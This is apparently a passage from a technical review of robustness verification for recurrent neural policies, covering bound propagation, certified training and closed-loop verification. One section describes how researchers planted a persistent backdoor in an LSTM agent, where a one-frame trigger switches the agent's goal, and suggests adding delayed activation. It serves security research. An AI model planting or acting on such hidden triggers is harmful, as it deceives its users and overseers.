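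A perturbation can also act on the gates themselves. In a GRU, whose gate z_t mixes the old state with the candidate c_t, small changes Δ in these parts give

Δh_t ≈ (1 − z_t) ⊙ Δh_{t-1} + z_t ⊙ Δc_t + (c_t − h_{t-1}) ⊙ Δz_t.

The middle term is the new error that enters through the candidate. A gate near 0 suppresses this term but not the last one, which is largest when the candidate differs a lot from what the network has stored. This is usually the case when a network is holding on to an old signal.

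For example, suppose a memory entry is 1, the candidate is 0, and the gate's input is −6. The logistic function turns −6 into a gate value of 0.0025, so the entry becomes 0.9975. If the perturbed pixels raise the gate's input to 0, the gate opens to 0.5 and the entry falls to 0.5 in one step. The gate then closes again, so the error shrinks slowly, and a hundred steps later the entry is still 0.39 below its nominal value.

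L2 regularisation is a common training penalty that pulls weights towards 0. When all of a MinGRU's gate weights are 0, the gate value is 0.5, so each entry of the hidden state loses half its old content at every step and 99.9% of it within ten steps. The penalty should therefore shorten persistence in entries that would otherwise hold information for long periods. Wang and colleagues warn that it might make a MinGRU retain old observations for longer, which is possible for entries that would otherwise replace their content at every step.

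### Triggers planted in training

The clearest demonstrations of long-lasting effects come from agents with backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants during training and can later switch on with a particular input, called the trigger. In image classifiers, the effect normally lasts only while the trigger is visible. In *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) created a backdoor that stays active after the trigger has gone.

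Yang and colleagues' agent crosses a grid with holes to reach the top right corner, seeing only the 3 × 3 cells around it. During training, they rewarded it for going to the top left corner instead whenever a coloured patch had appeared, even if only for one step. Without the patch, the resulting LSTM reached the correct corner in 96.2% of runs on a 19 × 19 grid with 19 holes, almost as often as a clean agent (99.5%). With the patch, it reached the attacker's corner in 99.6% of runs on a 27 × 27 grid with 27 holes, but in only 54.9% on a 7 × 7 grid with seven holes, possibly because the memory had too little time to settle.

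Yang and colleagues also recorded the internal states of both agents over 350 runs, with the patch always appearing at step 12. Some units in each agent did not respond, and others reacted briefly and returned to normal. Some units in the backdoored agent, but none in the other, moved to a new level and stayed there for a long time. When the researchers changed the values of these units by hand, the agent headed for the other corner but still avoided holes. A few units apparently stored the goal, separately from the skill of moving around.

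They suggest that an attacker could also add an incubation period, so that the agent behaves normally until a critical decision. They showed experimentally that the effect lasts, but did not train an agent with such a delay.

Later work on backdoors often places the memory outside the policy. In *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (2025), the attacker's rule for showing the trigger has finite memory. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) considers triggers that are sequences of an opponent's moves. The backdoor stays dormant until the sequence is complete, but in the formal model the environment's state includes whether it is complete, so the policy needs no history. *PolicyGuard* (2026) also defines the sabotaged policy by whether the current state contains a trigger. These attacks can all unfold over time, but they provide little evidence about how long a hidden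 state preserves a perturbation.

Even the LSTM result is limited evidence about ordinary policies, because the training rewarded the agent for remembering the patch, and the patch was an obvious visual signal rather than a small change to the pixels. The clean agent, which had the same architecture, still went to the correct corner after seeing the patch, and its units responded only briefly or not at all. The experiment shows that an LSTM can turn one frame into a lasting change of goal, but not that normal training produces this response.

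One accidental finding is more relevant to ordinary agents. On an empty 23 × 23 grid, the backdoored agent went to the attacker's corner although no patch had appeared. A sequence of common observations had shifted the units that stored its goal between steps 23 and 30. Yang and colleagues suspect that an input gate suddenly saturated or a forget gate dropped. All trials on an empty grid are identical, so this is a single case. However, they found other such sequences, mostly in grids quite unlike those used in training, and some of these switched the backdoor off.

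Agents without backdoors can also have units of this kind. The T-maze robot must store its goal after seeing a signal once, and Yang and colleagues expect that clean agents would develop lasting responses in grids that require a long detour. Training itself gives such agents a memory that one observation can switch, so a certificate must prove that no permitted perturbation switches it.

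## Bounding the hidden state of a recurrent network over many steps

To certify a policy over a sequence of observations, a verifier must account for every hidden state that the perturbed observations could produce. This set soon becomes too complicated to compute exactly, because each update distorts the set from the step before. Verifiers therefore compute a simpler shape that contains the set, such as a box, and check the policy's action for every hidden state in that shape.

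Most methods begin by unrolling the recurrent network over T steps into an equivalent feedforward network with T layers, in which all layers share their weights and layer t receives o_t as an extra input. Methods for feedforward networks then apply, but perturbations enter at every layer, and any slack in the bounds passes through the same weights again at each step. Exact solvers are rarely an option because they can handle only small networks with piecewise-linear activations such as max(0, v) (*RNN-Guard*, 2023), and the gates of an LSTM or a GRU use smooth activations.

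### Interval bounds

The simplest method stores a lower and an upper limit for each entry of the hidden state. Take the plain network h_t = tanh(W h_{t-1} + U o_t + b), and suppose the adversary can change each entry of each observation by at most ε. If the box at step t − 1 has centre c and half-widths r, the input to tanh lies in a box with

centre W c + U o_t + b and half-widths |W| r + ε |U| 1,

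where |W| and |U| contain the absolute values of the weights and 1 is a vector of ones. Because tanh is an increasing function, the verifier applies it to both ends of each range to get the next box. It starts from the known initial hidden state, with r = 0, and repeats the calculation up to the last step. The whole procedure costs about as much as running the network twice.

A box records the range of each entry but not how the entries vary together, and over many steps this omission can ruin the bounds. Consider a memory with two entries, p and q, that rotates by 45 degrees and shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at each step:

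p' = 0.636 (p − q), q' = 0.636 (p + q),

since 0.9 × cos 45° is about 0.636. Every deviation becomes 10% shorter at each step, so this memory gradually forgets errors. But if p and q can each be off by r, the interval for p' has a half-width of 0.636 × (r + r) = 1.27r, and so does the interval for q'. The growth factor is 0.9 × √2.

The first box is correct, because p' can be off by 1.27r. The overestimate starts one step later, when the new first entry is 0.636 (p' − q') = −0.81q. The two contributions of p cancel, so the entry can be off by at most 0.81r. Interval arithmetic treats p' and q' as independent and adds their contributions, which gives 1.62r. From then on, the overestimate doubles every two steps.

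| Steps | Largest true deviation of an entry | Half-width of the box |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81r | 1.62r |
| 8 | 0.43r | 6.9r |
| 20 | 0.12r | 124r |
| 40 | 0.015r | 15,500r |

The gap is just as bad under a sustained attack. If the adversary perturbs both entries by up to ε at each of 20 steps, neither entry can end up more than 10.5ε from its nominal value, but the box extends 453ε to either side.

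In a tanh network the entries stay between −1 and 1, so the box stops growing once it fills this range. By then the certificate has to hold for every possible hidden state, a test that a policy fails wherever it needs its memory. A disc would have avoided the problem in this example, because it shrinks along with the true deviations. (Proofs of contraction rely on finding a measure of distance that suits the network in this way.)

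### Substituting back to the observations

A verifier can keep track of cancellations by storing bounds as formulas instead of numbers. It encloses each activation function between two straight lines over the range of possible inputs. For example, tanh(v) lies within 0.069 of the line 0.786v when v is between −0.5 and 0.5. *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) extended this technique from feedforward to recurrent networks.

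Suppose the verifier wants an upper bound on an action's score, s = w · h_T + d. Each entry of h_T is an activation applied to one entry of y_T = W h_{T-1} + U o_T + b. The verifier replaces the entry by its upper line if its weight in w is positive, and by its lower line if the weight is negative. This gives a bound that is linear in y_T, and therefore in h_{T-1} and o_T. The verifier then treats h_{T-1} in the same way and continues back to the fixed initial hidden state. Only the observations remain:

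s ≤ k + Σ_t g_t · (o_t + δ_t).

The number k and the vectors g_t come from the lines and the weights. If each entry of an observation can change by at most ε, the worst perturbation raises the right-hand side by ε times the sum of the absolute values of all entries of the g_t. If instead the Euclidean length of each δ_t is at most ε, the increase is ε Σ ‖g_t‖. For a total Euclidean budget B over all steps, the increase is B√(Σ ‖g_t‖²). A lower bound on the score works the same way, with the choice of lines reversed.

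The rotating memory has no activations to replace, so substitution gives the exact answer. In a real network, replacing activations with lines introduces errors that grow quickly with the width of the input range. Between −0.1 and 0.1, tanh(v) stays within 0.0007 of a suitable line, but a range five times as wide makes the error about a hundred times as large. Loose bounds at one step widen the ranges at the next, so the lines there fit even less well.

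The verifier also needs the ranges before it can draw the lines. It computes them in order from step 1, with a separate backward pass for each step, so the number of substitutions grows with the square of the horizon, from 55 for ten steps to 5,050 for a hundred.

The way a verifier compares scores also affects which decisions it can certify. Ko and colleagues certify a decision if the lower bound on its score exceeds the upper bound on every other score. Suppose two scores are 2 and 1.5, and a perturbation can raise or lower both together by up to 1. Their ranges, 1 to 3 and 0.5 to 2.5, overlap, so the test fails even though the first score is always 0.5 higher. Later verifiers avoid this problem by bounding the difference between the scores directly.

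### Why an LSTM needs planes

An LSTM multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the perturbation. Its output is h_t = G_t ⊙ tanh(C_t), so each entry has the form σ(x) tanh(y), where σ is the logistic function, x is the input to the output gate and y is an entry of the cell state. The cell update contains two more products, one for the forget gate and one for the input gate.

Ko and colleagues enclose the surface z = σ(x) tanh(y), where σ(x) is the gate, between two planes of the form Ax + By + C. Both variables stay in the bound, and each can be traced back to earlier observations. Bounding σ(x) and tanh(y) with separate lines and multiplying them would produce a term in x·y, so the bound would no longer be linear and the verifier could not continue the substitution. Replacing the gate with a constant would keep the bound linear but lose the link between the gate and the observation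 that controls it.

For x between 0.4 and 1.6 and y between 0.23 and 0.77, the plane 0.04x + 0.46y + 0.01 lies below the surface everywhere. At the upper corner, where x = 1.6 and y = 0.77, the product is 0.54 and the plane is at 0.43. The best constant lower bound for the same rectangle is only 0.14. The plane comes from an example by Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*. (The range they print for y, −0.79 to 0.62, must be a slip, since at x = 1.6 and y = −0.79 the plane would be well above the surface.)

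No simple formula gives the best planes, so POPQORN searches for them by gradient descent, separately for every product. Over seven steps, an LSTM with 32 units has 672 such products, each of which needs an upper and a lower plane.

### What POPQORN could certify

Ko and colleagues tested their method on classifiers that read an image of a handwritten digit in 4, 7 or 14 slices, one per time step. For each image, they searched for the largest ε at which they could still certify the label when every pixel of every slice may change by ε. They also ran an attack, which gives an upper limit on the true robustness. Pixel values run over a range of 1, and the averages for an LSTM with 32 units were:

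| Time steps | Certified ε | Smallest successful attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.255 | 13 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.264 | 16 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.315 | 32 |

The true limit lies between the two columns. Cutting the same images into more slices halved the certified ε, while the attack needed slightly larger perturbations. This suggests that the bounds became looser with length, rather than that the networks became more fragile, but the attack may also have become less effective on longer sequences.

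The calculation was slow. On a server with 16 graphics processors, it took about four hours for 1,000 images with four steps and a day with 14 steps.

In a second experiment, Ko and colleagues perturbed the input at only one time step of an LSTM that reads a digit as a series of pen movements. Points late in the series tended to have larger certified limits than early ones. Ko and colleagues attribute this to the task, since an early movement shifts everything drawn after it. Ryou and colleagues found the same pattern in sliced images but attribute it to the verifier, because looseness in the bounds at the first slice carries through every later step. Both effects may contribute, and certified limits alone can't separate them. A small limit for an early observation is therefore weak evidence that the network is sensitive to it. Attacking one step at a time would better test how the effect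 of a perturbation persists.

### Zonotopes and better planes

Cert-RNN, a verifier from 2021, uses zonotopes instead of separate upper and lower bounds. A zonotope describes the hidden state as

h = c + e_1 v_1 + e_2 v_2 + … + e_n v_n,

where c is the centre, the v_i are fixed vectors and each e_i can take any value from −1 to 1. Entries that depend on the same e_i vary together. In the rotating memory, the verifier only has to rotate and shrink the vectors, so the result is exact. Each activation, however, adds an error term with its own e_i. A plain network with 32 entries adds 3,200 of them over 100 steps unless the verifier merges some.

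According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), Cert-RNN overcame limitations of POPQORN by keeping these correlations and handling the nonlinear operations faster. *RNN-Guard* also rates Cert-RNN as more precise and efficient, but it wrongly describes POPQORN as an interval method. That would make the advantage of zonotopes seem more fundamental than it is, because the linear bounds with substitution that POPQORN uses also preserve correlations.

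PROVER, the verifier by Ryou and colleagues, keeps the linear bounds but finds the planes differently. It draws 100 random points from the rectangle of possible values for x and y. A small linear program then finds the plane that lies below the surface at all these points with the smallest total gap. The plane may cut through the surface between the points, so PROVER computes the worst violation and lowers the plane by that amount. This makes the plane valid whichever points were drawn, although the choice of points affects how tight it is. The worst violation can occur only at a corner or where a derivative is zero, and these places can be found by solving a few simple equations.

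The tightest plane for each product may not give the best bound on the final score. Ryou and colleagues illustrate this with a single LSTM cell whose input lies between −1.2 and 1.2. They need to prove that one output always exceeds another. The difference is always at least about 0.10, but the tightest planes give a lower bound of −0.11, so the result is "unknown".

To improve on this, PROVER computes five candidate planes for each bound, one from the whole rectangle and four from triangular parts of it. A weighted average of valid planes is also valid if the weights are positive and add up to 1, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to raise the final bound while keeping it sound. In the example, the bound reaches 0.01, which is enough for a certificate.

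In a comparison on ten images of seven slices each, with only the first slice perturbed, POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per image. PROVER took 65 seconds with single planes and 348 with learned averages, and both versions certified larger perturbations than POPQORN. When all slices could change by 0.01 per pixel, PROVER with learned averages certified 91% of correctly classified images with four slices and 63% with seven. Certification took 14.5 seconds with four slices and 32.1 seconds with seven.

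Adding layers reduced the certified share less than adding time steps did. With four slices and three LSTM layers, the certified share was 95% using learned averages and 65% using single planes. Ryou and colleagues suspect that additional layers give the optimisation more planes to adjust. They also certified inputs for a network that uses motion-sensor data to recognise activities such as walking, and that has four layers of 256 units.

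### Very quiet perturbations of speech

Ryou and colleagues were the first to certify recurrent speech classifiers of realistic complexity. Their spoken-digit network classified 83.6% of recordings correctly and processed about 15 time steps per recording. They set the perturbation limit relative to the loudest point of each recording. At −90 decibels, or 1/31,600 of the peak, their method, PROVER, certified 86% of the correctly classified recordings using single planes. On a set of 35 spoken commands, PROVER with learned averages certified 75% at −110 decibels and 46% at −100 decibels.

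These perturbations are extremely quiet. In a 16-bit recording at full volume, the smallest possible change is 1/32,768 of the peak, or about −90 decibels. A guarantee at −100 decibels only covers changes less than a third that size. The result shows that the method can handle an LSTM with realistic speech input, but the guarantee gives little protection against an audible attack.

The speech experiments also show that intervals can weaken certification before the input reaches the recurrent part of the network. The sound first passes through operations that include squares and logarithms. When Ryou and colleagues used intervals instead of linear bounds for these two operations, the certified share fell from 86% to 61% at −90 decibels, and from 70% to 20% at −80. In a game-playing agent, the image encoder comes before the recurrent part, so loose bounds in the encoder would weaken every certificate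 for the recurrent part.

### Flatter planes in DeepPrism

The two planes that bound a product above and below, together with the sides of the rectangle, enclose a block with slanted ends. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) chooses the planes to make this block small. The block's volume is the area of the rectangle times the distance between the planes at its centre. The paper's verifier, DeepPrism, minimises 0.674 times this distance plus 0.326 times a measure of the planes' tilt. It uses the tilt measure in place of the block's surface area.

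Lin and colleagues compared three verifiers, using single planes for PROVER and DeepPrism. Each cell gives the share of 100 samples that were certified and the time per sample in seconds. The first two rows are for an LSTM with one layer of 32 units.

| Task | Perturbation | RNN-Guard | PROVER | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit images, 4 steps | 0.012 | 40%, 5.8 | 45%, 1.5 | 83%, 1.8 |
| Digit images, 7 steps | 0.012 | 7%, 10.9 | 14%, 2.7 | 53%, 3.0 |
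| Spoken digits | −90 dB | 27%, 94.8 | 86%, 21.7 | 88%, 20.9 |
| Spoken commands | −100 dB | 20%, 57.1 | 44%, 18.1 | 46%, 15.1 |
| Film reviews | 0.05 | 51%, 57.1 | 77%, 22.2 | 84%, 22.8 |

The gains are large on images and small on speech. DeepPrism's objective and constraints both separate into one part for each plane, so solving for the upper and lower planes together gives the same planes as solving for each alone. This weakens Lin and colleagues' argument that earlier methods lost precision by choosing the two planes independently. The volume criterion isn't really new either because, as Lin and colleagues note, minimising PROVER's total gap with many evenly spread sample points also amounts to minimising the distance at the centre.

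That leaves the penalty on tilt as the main difference. Flatter planes have smaller coefficients. Substitution multiplies these coefficients from step to step, so flatter planes may carry forward less of the slack from earlier steps. This would explain why a plane that fits its own product less closely can give a better final bound.

Lin and colleagues describe the effect of the choice of relaxation as "not significant" once both verifiers average several planes with learned weights. How finely they divide the rectangle matters more. For a two-layer network with four steps and ε = 0.020, DeepPrism certified 7% of images with two side-by-side rectangles, 54% with four and 64% with sixteen, while the time rose from 17 to 38 seconds. For a one-layer network with seven steps, however, even sixteen rectangles certified only 3% at this ε.

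### Splitting a few neurons at selected steps

*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) starts from POPQORN's bounds and tries to refine them only where they fail. For example, if the input v to the ReLU activation, max(0, v), lies between −1 and 3, the interval contains the kink at 0, and the verifier encloses the curve between the lines 0.75v and 0.75v + 0.75. If the sign of v is known, ReLU is exactly 0 for negative v and exactly v for positive v.

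The verifier can therefore split a proof into two cases, v ≤ 0 and v ≥ 0. Every perturbed run belongs to at least one case, so the certificate holds if both proofs succeed. In an illustration by Lin and Hong, the correct class has a lower bound of 0.18 and its strongest competitor has an upper bound of 0.21, so these bounds don't certify the decision. Splitting one neuron at the first step changes them to 0.23 and 0.19 in one case and to 0.27 and 0.17 in the other. The decision is then certified because the correct class's lower bound exceeds the competitor's upper bound in both cases.

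Tanh and the logistic function have no kink, and their bounds remain inexact after a split. Lin and Hong therefore place the split for their LSTM where it most reduces the area between the upper and lower lines.

Splitting every hidden entry at every step is infeasible because the number of cases can double with each split, and a network with 128 hidden entries and 45 steps has 5,760 places to split. Lin and Hong rank these places with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each hidden entry contributes to the score. They keep the top five candidates whose range includes zero and split them in time order, because a tighter bound at an early step improves the bounds at all later steps. A poor ranking wastes computation but cannot produce a false certificate.

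The experiments used 50 samples in each setting. Each test raised ε in steps of 0.001 until POPQORN's bounds first failed to certify the sample, then tried to certify it at that ε by splitting. For a tanh network with 16 hidden entries, splitting certified 35 of the 50 samples on photographs divided into eight time steps, and 16 with 32 steps. On pen movements, it certified 30 samples for the same kind of network with 30 steps, and 16 with 45 steps. Splitting helped less on larger networks. With 128 entries and 45 steps, it certified six samples for ReLU and one for tanh.

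In a small LSTM with eight hidden entries, splitting verified 38 of the 49 samples that had previously failed at two time steps, but only 15 of 50 at seven. The refined method was always slower than the original, especially for tanh, where the verifier has to compute new lines in every case.

The number of rescued samples overstates the practical gain, since each one shows only that the certified ε can rise by at least one step of 0.001. The more useful result is that the benefit shrinks quickly as sequences get longer. Five splits can remove much of the slack from eight time steps, but not from 45.

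### Training a network that is easy to certify

Training can also produce weights that make the bounds tight. Ordinary training reduces the error of the scores on unperturbed inputs, whereas certified training reduces the error of a worst case made up of a lower bound on the correct score and upper bounds on all the others. A training example is certified if the lower bound on the correct score is higher than every one of those upper bounds. The bounds are functions of the weights, so the usual gradient methods apply.

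Intervals suit this purpose because they take little enough computation to use at every training step. Their looseness also matters less, since training can move towards weights that give tighter intervals. But this changes the kind of memory the network can have. In a linear memory without new perturbations, the box is certain to stop growing only if the absolute weights in each row of W add up to at most 1. The rotating memory meets this condition only if its shrink factor falls from 0.9 to 0.71. It would then retain 3% of a stored value after ten steps, instead of 35%.

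Interval bounds can stay exact when a memory keeps each value in its own entry, without mixing. For the scalar memory h_t = a h_{t-1} + o_t, they are exact even at a = 1. Interval training should therefore favour memories that store values separately, but it also rewards a network for forgetting, because a forgotten observation cannot affect later steps.

*RNN-Guard* notes that certified training can reduce accuracy on clean inputs. For an agent, part of this loss could be a shorter memory. A shorter memory might not show in a task where the current observation is enough, but it would leave the policy guessing in a T-maze with a long corridor. Anyone who trains a recurrent policy this way should test its clean return on tasks that require memory, as well as its certified share.

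Text is also difficult because an attacker replaces whole words. The film-review experiment represents each word as a list of numbers and limits the change to each number. A synonym may lie outside these limits, and most points inside them do not correspond to any word, so this kind of certificate does not directly cover word substitutions. Sensor readings fit the model better because they can contain small numerical errors.

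### From labels to actions

The four studies by Ko, Ryou, Lin and their co-authors all tested classifiers, and none applied its bounds to a reinforcement-learning policy. Extending the bounds to a policy with discrete actions takes little new mathematics. The verifier treats the actions as labels and computes a sequence certificate for each time step. It can reuse the ranges it computed for earlier steps because they remain valid.

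The certified shares from classifiers are harder to apply to agents. An agent needs a certificate for every action, not only the last, so the relevant figure is the number of steps before the first "unknown", which experiments on classifiers don't report. Even if each step independently had a 95% chance of being certified, the chance of certifying 20 steps in a row would be only 36%.

The other obstacle is the number of steps. The LSTM experiments used at most 14 steps on images and about 15 on spoken digits. Those on plain recurrent networks used up to 45, which is less than half the length of a typical round of Pong. The inputs were also small. When a digit image is cut into seven slices, each slice has 112 pixels, about a sixtieth as many as a Pong frame.

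For a policy with continuous actions, the same methods can bound how far a steering angle deviates from its nominal value, but bounding the resulting drift also requires bounds on how the environment responds.

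## Verifying a recurrent policy together with its environment

Once a perturbation changes an action, bounds computed along a recorded run no longer apply, and a verifier has to follow the closed loop of environment and network. The set it must bound then contains pairs (s, h), where s is the true state of the environment at a step and h is the hidden state that the policy carries into that step:

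R_{t+1} = { (D(s, π(h')), h') : (s, h) in R_t, h' = f(h, g(s) + δ), ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }.

As before, D gives the environment's next state and g gives the clean observation. R_t contains every pair of environment state s and hidden state that can be reached after t steps, and R_0 pairs every permitted starting state with the initial hidden state. The policy is safe for T steps if no pair in R_0, …, R_T has a forbidden s. The proof allows the policy's actions to differ from those of the nominal run, so it also suits continuous actions.

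The verifier has to track the environment's state and the policy's memory together. Suppose a cart starts at a position s, up to 1 m to either side of a mark. The policy reads s once, with an error of up to 0.1 m, stores the reading h, and later moves the cart by −h. Since h is always within 0.1 m of s, the cart ends up within 0.1 m of the mark. A verifier that stores separate intervals for s and h loses this link. It has to allow for a cart at 1 m with a stored reading of −1.1 m, so it can only guarantee that the cart ends up within 2.1 m of the mark.

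Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023) point out in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* that most closed-loop verifiers avoid the problem by assuming a controller without memory. *Closing the Loop* (2026) is a recent example, in which the controller is a function of the current state.

### Unrolling the policy inside the loop

*Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first method for recurrent agents. The network must use ReLU activations, and the environment must be deterministic. Linear constraints must describe, exactly or approximately, how the environment changes and what the agent observes. The verifier can prove that a condition holds after k steps, or that one condition holds until another becomes true within k steps.

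The method turns the whole run into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU, y = max(0, v), becomes four constraints with a variable d that is either 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ M d, y ≤ v + M(1 − d),

where M is larger than any value v can take. With d = 1 the constraints force y = v, and with d = 0 they force y = 0. A solver then searches for a run that starts in a permitted state, obeys all the constraints and breaks the property. If it finds one, the run is a counterexample. If it establishes that none exists, the property holds for the modelled system.

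An action depends on all observations so far, so the encoding adds a separate unrolled network for every step. For eight steps, the networks have lengths 1 to 8 and contain 36 copies of the recurrent update. Akintunde and colleagues compared two ways of feeding in the observations. The first multiplies them all by the input weights at the start and carries the results forward. The second carries the raw observations forward until the network uses them. The carried values have to bypass the activation, because ReLU would set negative values to 0. The test agent was a network with 16 hidden units that balanced a pendulum. Each raw observation had two numbers, the angle and its rate of change, while each transformed one had 16, so the program for eight steps had 4,970 variables with raw observations and 11,130 with transformed ones.

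The pendulum started between 0 and π/64 to the right of vertical, possibly already moving further right. The verifier checked whether it could be more than a given angle to the left of vertical after up to eight steps. With raw readings, no check took more than 32 seconds, and the eight-step checks took about 0.7 seconds. With transformed readings, the eight-step checks took between 4 and 12 minutes. One counterexample started with the pendulum upright and at rest. After the agent pushed it the same way three times in a row, it was 0.046 radians to the left and still falling.

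These results concern a small neural network that approximated the pendulum's motion. The check does not account for the difference between this model and a real pendulum, so a proof might not hold for the real one. It also assumes unperturbed observations. Akintunde and colleagues did not include an adversary, but one would be easy to add. The perturbations δ_0, …, δ_k can be extra entries of the starting state, each between −ε and ε, which the environment applies one at a time. This also covers adaptive adversaries, since the loop is deterministic. A total Euclidean budget would not fit this check, because its constraint is quadratic.

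### Reusing the hidden state

Most of the 36 copies are redundant, because the network for step 8 recomputes hidden states that the network for step 7 already contains. Hosseini and Lomuscio instead define each hidden state from the previous one within the program, so eight steps need only eight copies. Their environment can also be non-deterministic, so the same state and action may lead to any state in a given set. This can account for errors in the pendulum model, or let an adversary choose a new δ at every step.

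They describe the procedure for a fixed number of steps as sound and complete, but their pseudocode computes one set of environment states and a separate set of hidden states. Taken literally, this would lose the link between the cart's position and its stored reading, and the verifier would reject some safe policies. Completeness requires the solver to use the same variables for a state wherever it appears, which a mixed-integer program can do. (The pseudocode also starts from the condition to be proved instead of the initial states, presumably by mistake.) The three-page abstract has no experiments, so it doesn't show how large a network the method can handle. Even with one copy of the network per step, 16 hidden units over 100 steps need 1,600 binary variables for the network alone.

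### Invariants over the hidden state

An inductive invariant removes the need for a copy at each step. It is a condition that holds at the start and, whenever it holds at one step, also holds at the next. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) illustrate this in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* with a memory m that starts at 0 and becomes max(0, m + x) after each input x between −3 and 3. They want to prove that the output, which equals the new memory, stays below 16 for five steps.

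Their invariant is m_t ≤ 3(t − 1), where m_t is the memory before input t. It holds at t = 1. If it holds at t, the new memory is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, so the invariant also holds at t + 1. The output after five inputs is therefore at most 15. An ordinary verifier can check both the invariant and the conclusion on a single copy of the network, with the memory and the time t as extra inputs.

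To find an invariant automatically, Jacoby and colleagues assume that each memory entry stays between two straight lines in t and search for the slopes. If the verifier cannot prove that a line is an invariant, they make it steeper. If the line is an invariant but too loose to prove the property, they make it flatter. With several entries, the slopes depend on one another. In their example with two entries, the first becomes max(0, m_1 + m_2 − x) and the second max(0, −m_1 + m_2 + x). Suppose the upper limits grow by 8 and 3 per step. At t = 3 the entries can be as large as 16 and 6, so with x = −3 the first can rise to 16 + 6 + 3 = 25, above its next limit of 24. They therefore use a mixed-integer program to choose all the slopes in a layer together.

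The tests used six speaker-recognition networks, each with about 220 neurons and two, four or eight memory units per recurrent layer. Every input was a fixed vector repeated for 2 to 20 steps, and each entry could change by 0.01 at every step. The method proved 1,919 of 2,850 queries (67%), with a median time of 5.4 seconds, and left the rest undecided. Each query compared the correct speaker only with the runner-up, so a full certificate would also need queries for the other 18 speakers. On a smaller network and a sequence of 180 steps, the method took 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool of Akintunde and colleagues had not finished after 24 hours.

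The share of proved queries fell for longer sequences because the linear bounds keep growing even when the memory's deviation does not. For example, if the memory is h_t = 0.5 h_{t-1} + o_t and each observation is perturbed by up to 0.1, the memory never deviates by more than 0.2. The tightest linear bound that starts at 0 has a slope of 0.1, so it allows a deviation of 10 after 100 steps. A constant bound of 0.2 is also an invariant, since 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2, and it holds for any number of steps.

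Jacoby and colleagues model no environment and let the inputs vary freely within fixed boxes. Their result is a sequence certificate for a classifier. In a closed loop, the invariant must relate the memory to the environment's state, as |h − s| ≤ 0.1 does for the cart after it takes its reading. Separate limits on each memory entry cannot express this relation.

### Proofs without a time limit

Hosseini and Lomuscio's unbounded check applies the same kind of induction to the closed loop. To prove that a condition C always holds, it computes a set of hidden states meant to cover every time step, and uses that set to compute A, the set of all actions the policy might take while C holds. It then checks whether the environment stays in C whenever an action in A is taken from a state in C. If so, and if the run starts in C, the condition always holds.

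This test requires C itself to be an invariant for every combination of state and action. If C is the condition that the cart stays within 1 m of the mark, these combinations include a cart at 1 m that moves a further 1.1 m outwards, so the check fails although the real cart is safe. The algorithm returns "false" in such cases, but "unknown" would be more accurate. The algorithm's soundness depends on A containing every possible action, which the abstract describes as straightforward to show but does not prove.

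Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, proved that it is undecidable whether a neural agent and its environment ever reach a given set of states, even when the agent is a feed-forward network without memory. A sound verifier for this unbounded problem must therefore leave some cases unresolved, however long it runs.

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, extended the approach to linear temporal logic, a language for conditions such as "the robot always returns to its charger eventually". Their agents can be recurrent networks or state-space models, alone or in groups. Hosseini and colleagues combine mixed-integer programming with bound propagation and adaptive splitting, and report an order-of-magnitude speed-up on bounded properties in standard reinforcement-learning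 environments. They also claim the first verification of unbounded properties. Another approach, in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), uses hybrid zonotopes, which add yes/no variables to ordinary zonotopes so that one set can consist of several separate pieces. (Stability proofs for feedback loops take a different route and bound the long-term behaviour without listing reachable sets.)

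### Replacing the network with a finite-state controller

If the environment and the memory both have finitely many states, the pairs of environment state and memory state are easy to enumerate. A finite-state controller has a fixed number of memory nodes. One table gives the action, or the probability of each action, for every node and observation, and another gives the next node. *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2021) gives a five-state example in which three possible starting states look identical. A one-node controller that always goes up reaches the goal from only a third of the starts. A two-node controller can alternate between up and down and meet the required success rate of 90%.

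Carr and colleagues extract such a controller from a trained LSTM. They insert a small network that compresses the hidden state into B numbers and rounds each to −1, 0 or 1. This gives at most 3^B nodes, or 6,561 for B = 8. They run the modified policy and record which node follows each combination of node, action and observation. Combining the controller with the known model of the environment gives a Markov chain over pairs of environment state and controller node, and a model checker finds the exact probability of success by solving linear equations. If that probability is too low, they either allow more nodes or retrain the LSTM on runs from the states where the controller fails.

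The method can handle much larger environments than the mixed-integer programs can. On a 30 × 30 grid with a moving obstacle, which has about four million states, it took 17 hours to produce a controller that reached the goal without collision with probability 0.97. On a 40 × 40 grid it exceeded the limit of about 28 hours. The computation needed to extract the controller grows exponentially with B, which the user chooses, and the controller keeps only nodes that occur in the recorded runs. These two features weaken Marzari and Marchesini's objection that the computation for such extraction grows exponentially with the size of the hidden state.

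A proof about the controller does not apply to the network, as Carr and colleagues acknowledge. Rounding can merge two hidden states that lead the LSTM to different actions, and the recorded runs may miss some transitions. The simpler way to use the proof is to deploy the controller instead of the LSTM. The other is to measure how often the two disagree. If, given the same random events, their actions differ at least once in no more than 2% of episodes, their success probabilities differ by at most two percentage points. If this rate is estimated from a sample, the guarantee is only statistical.

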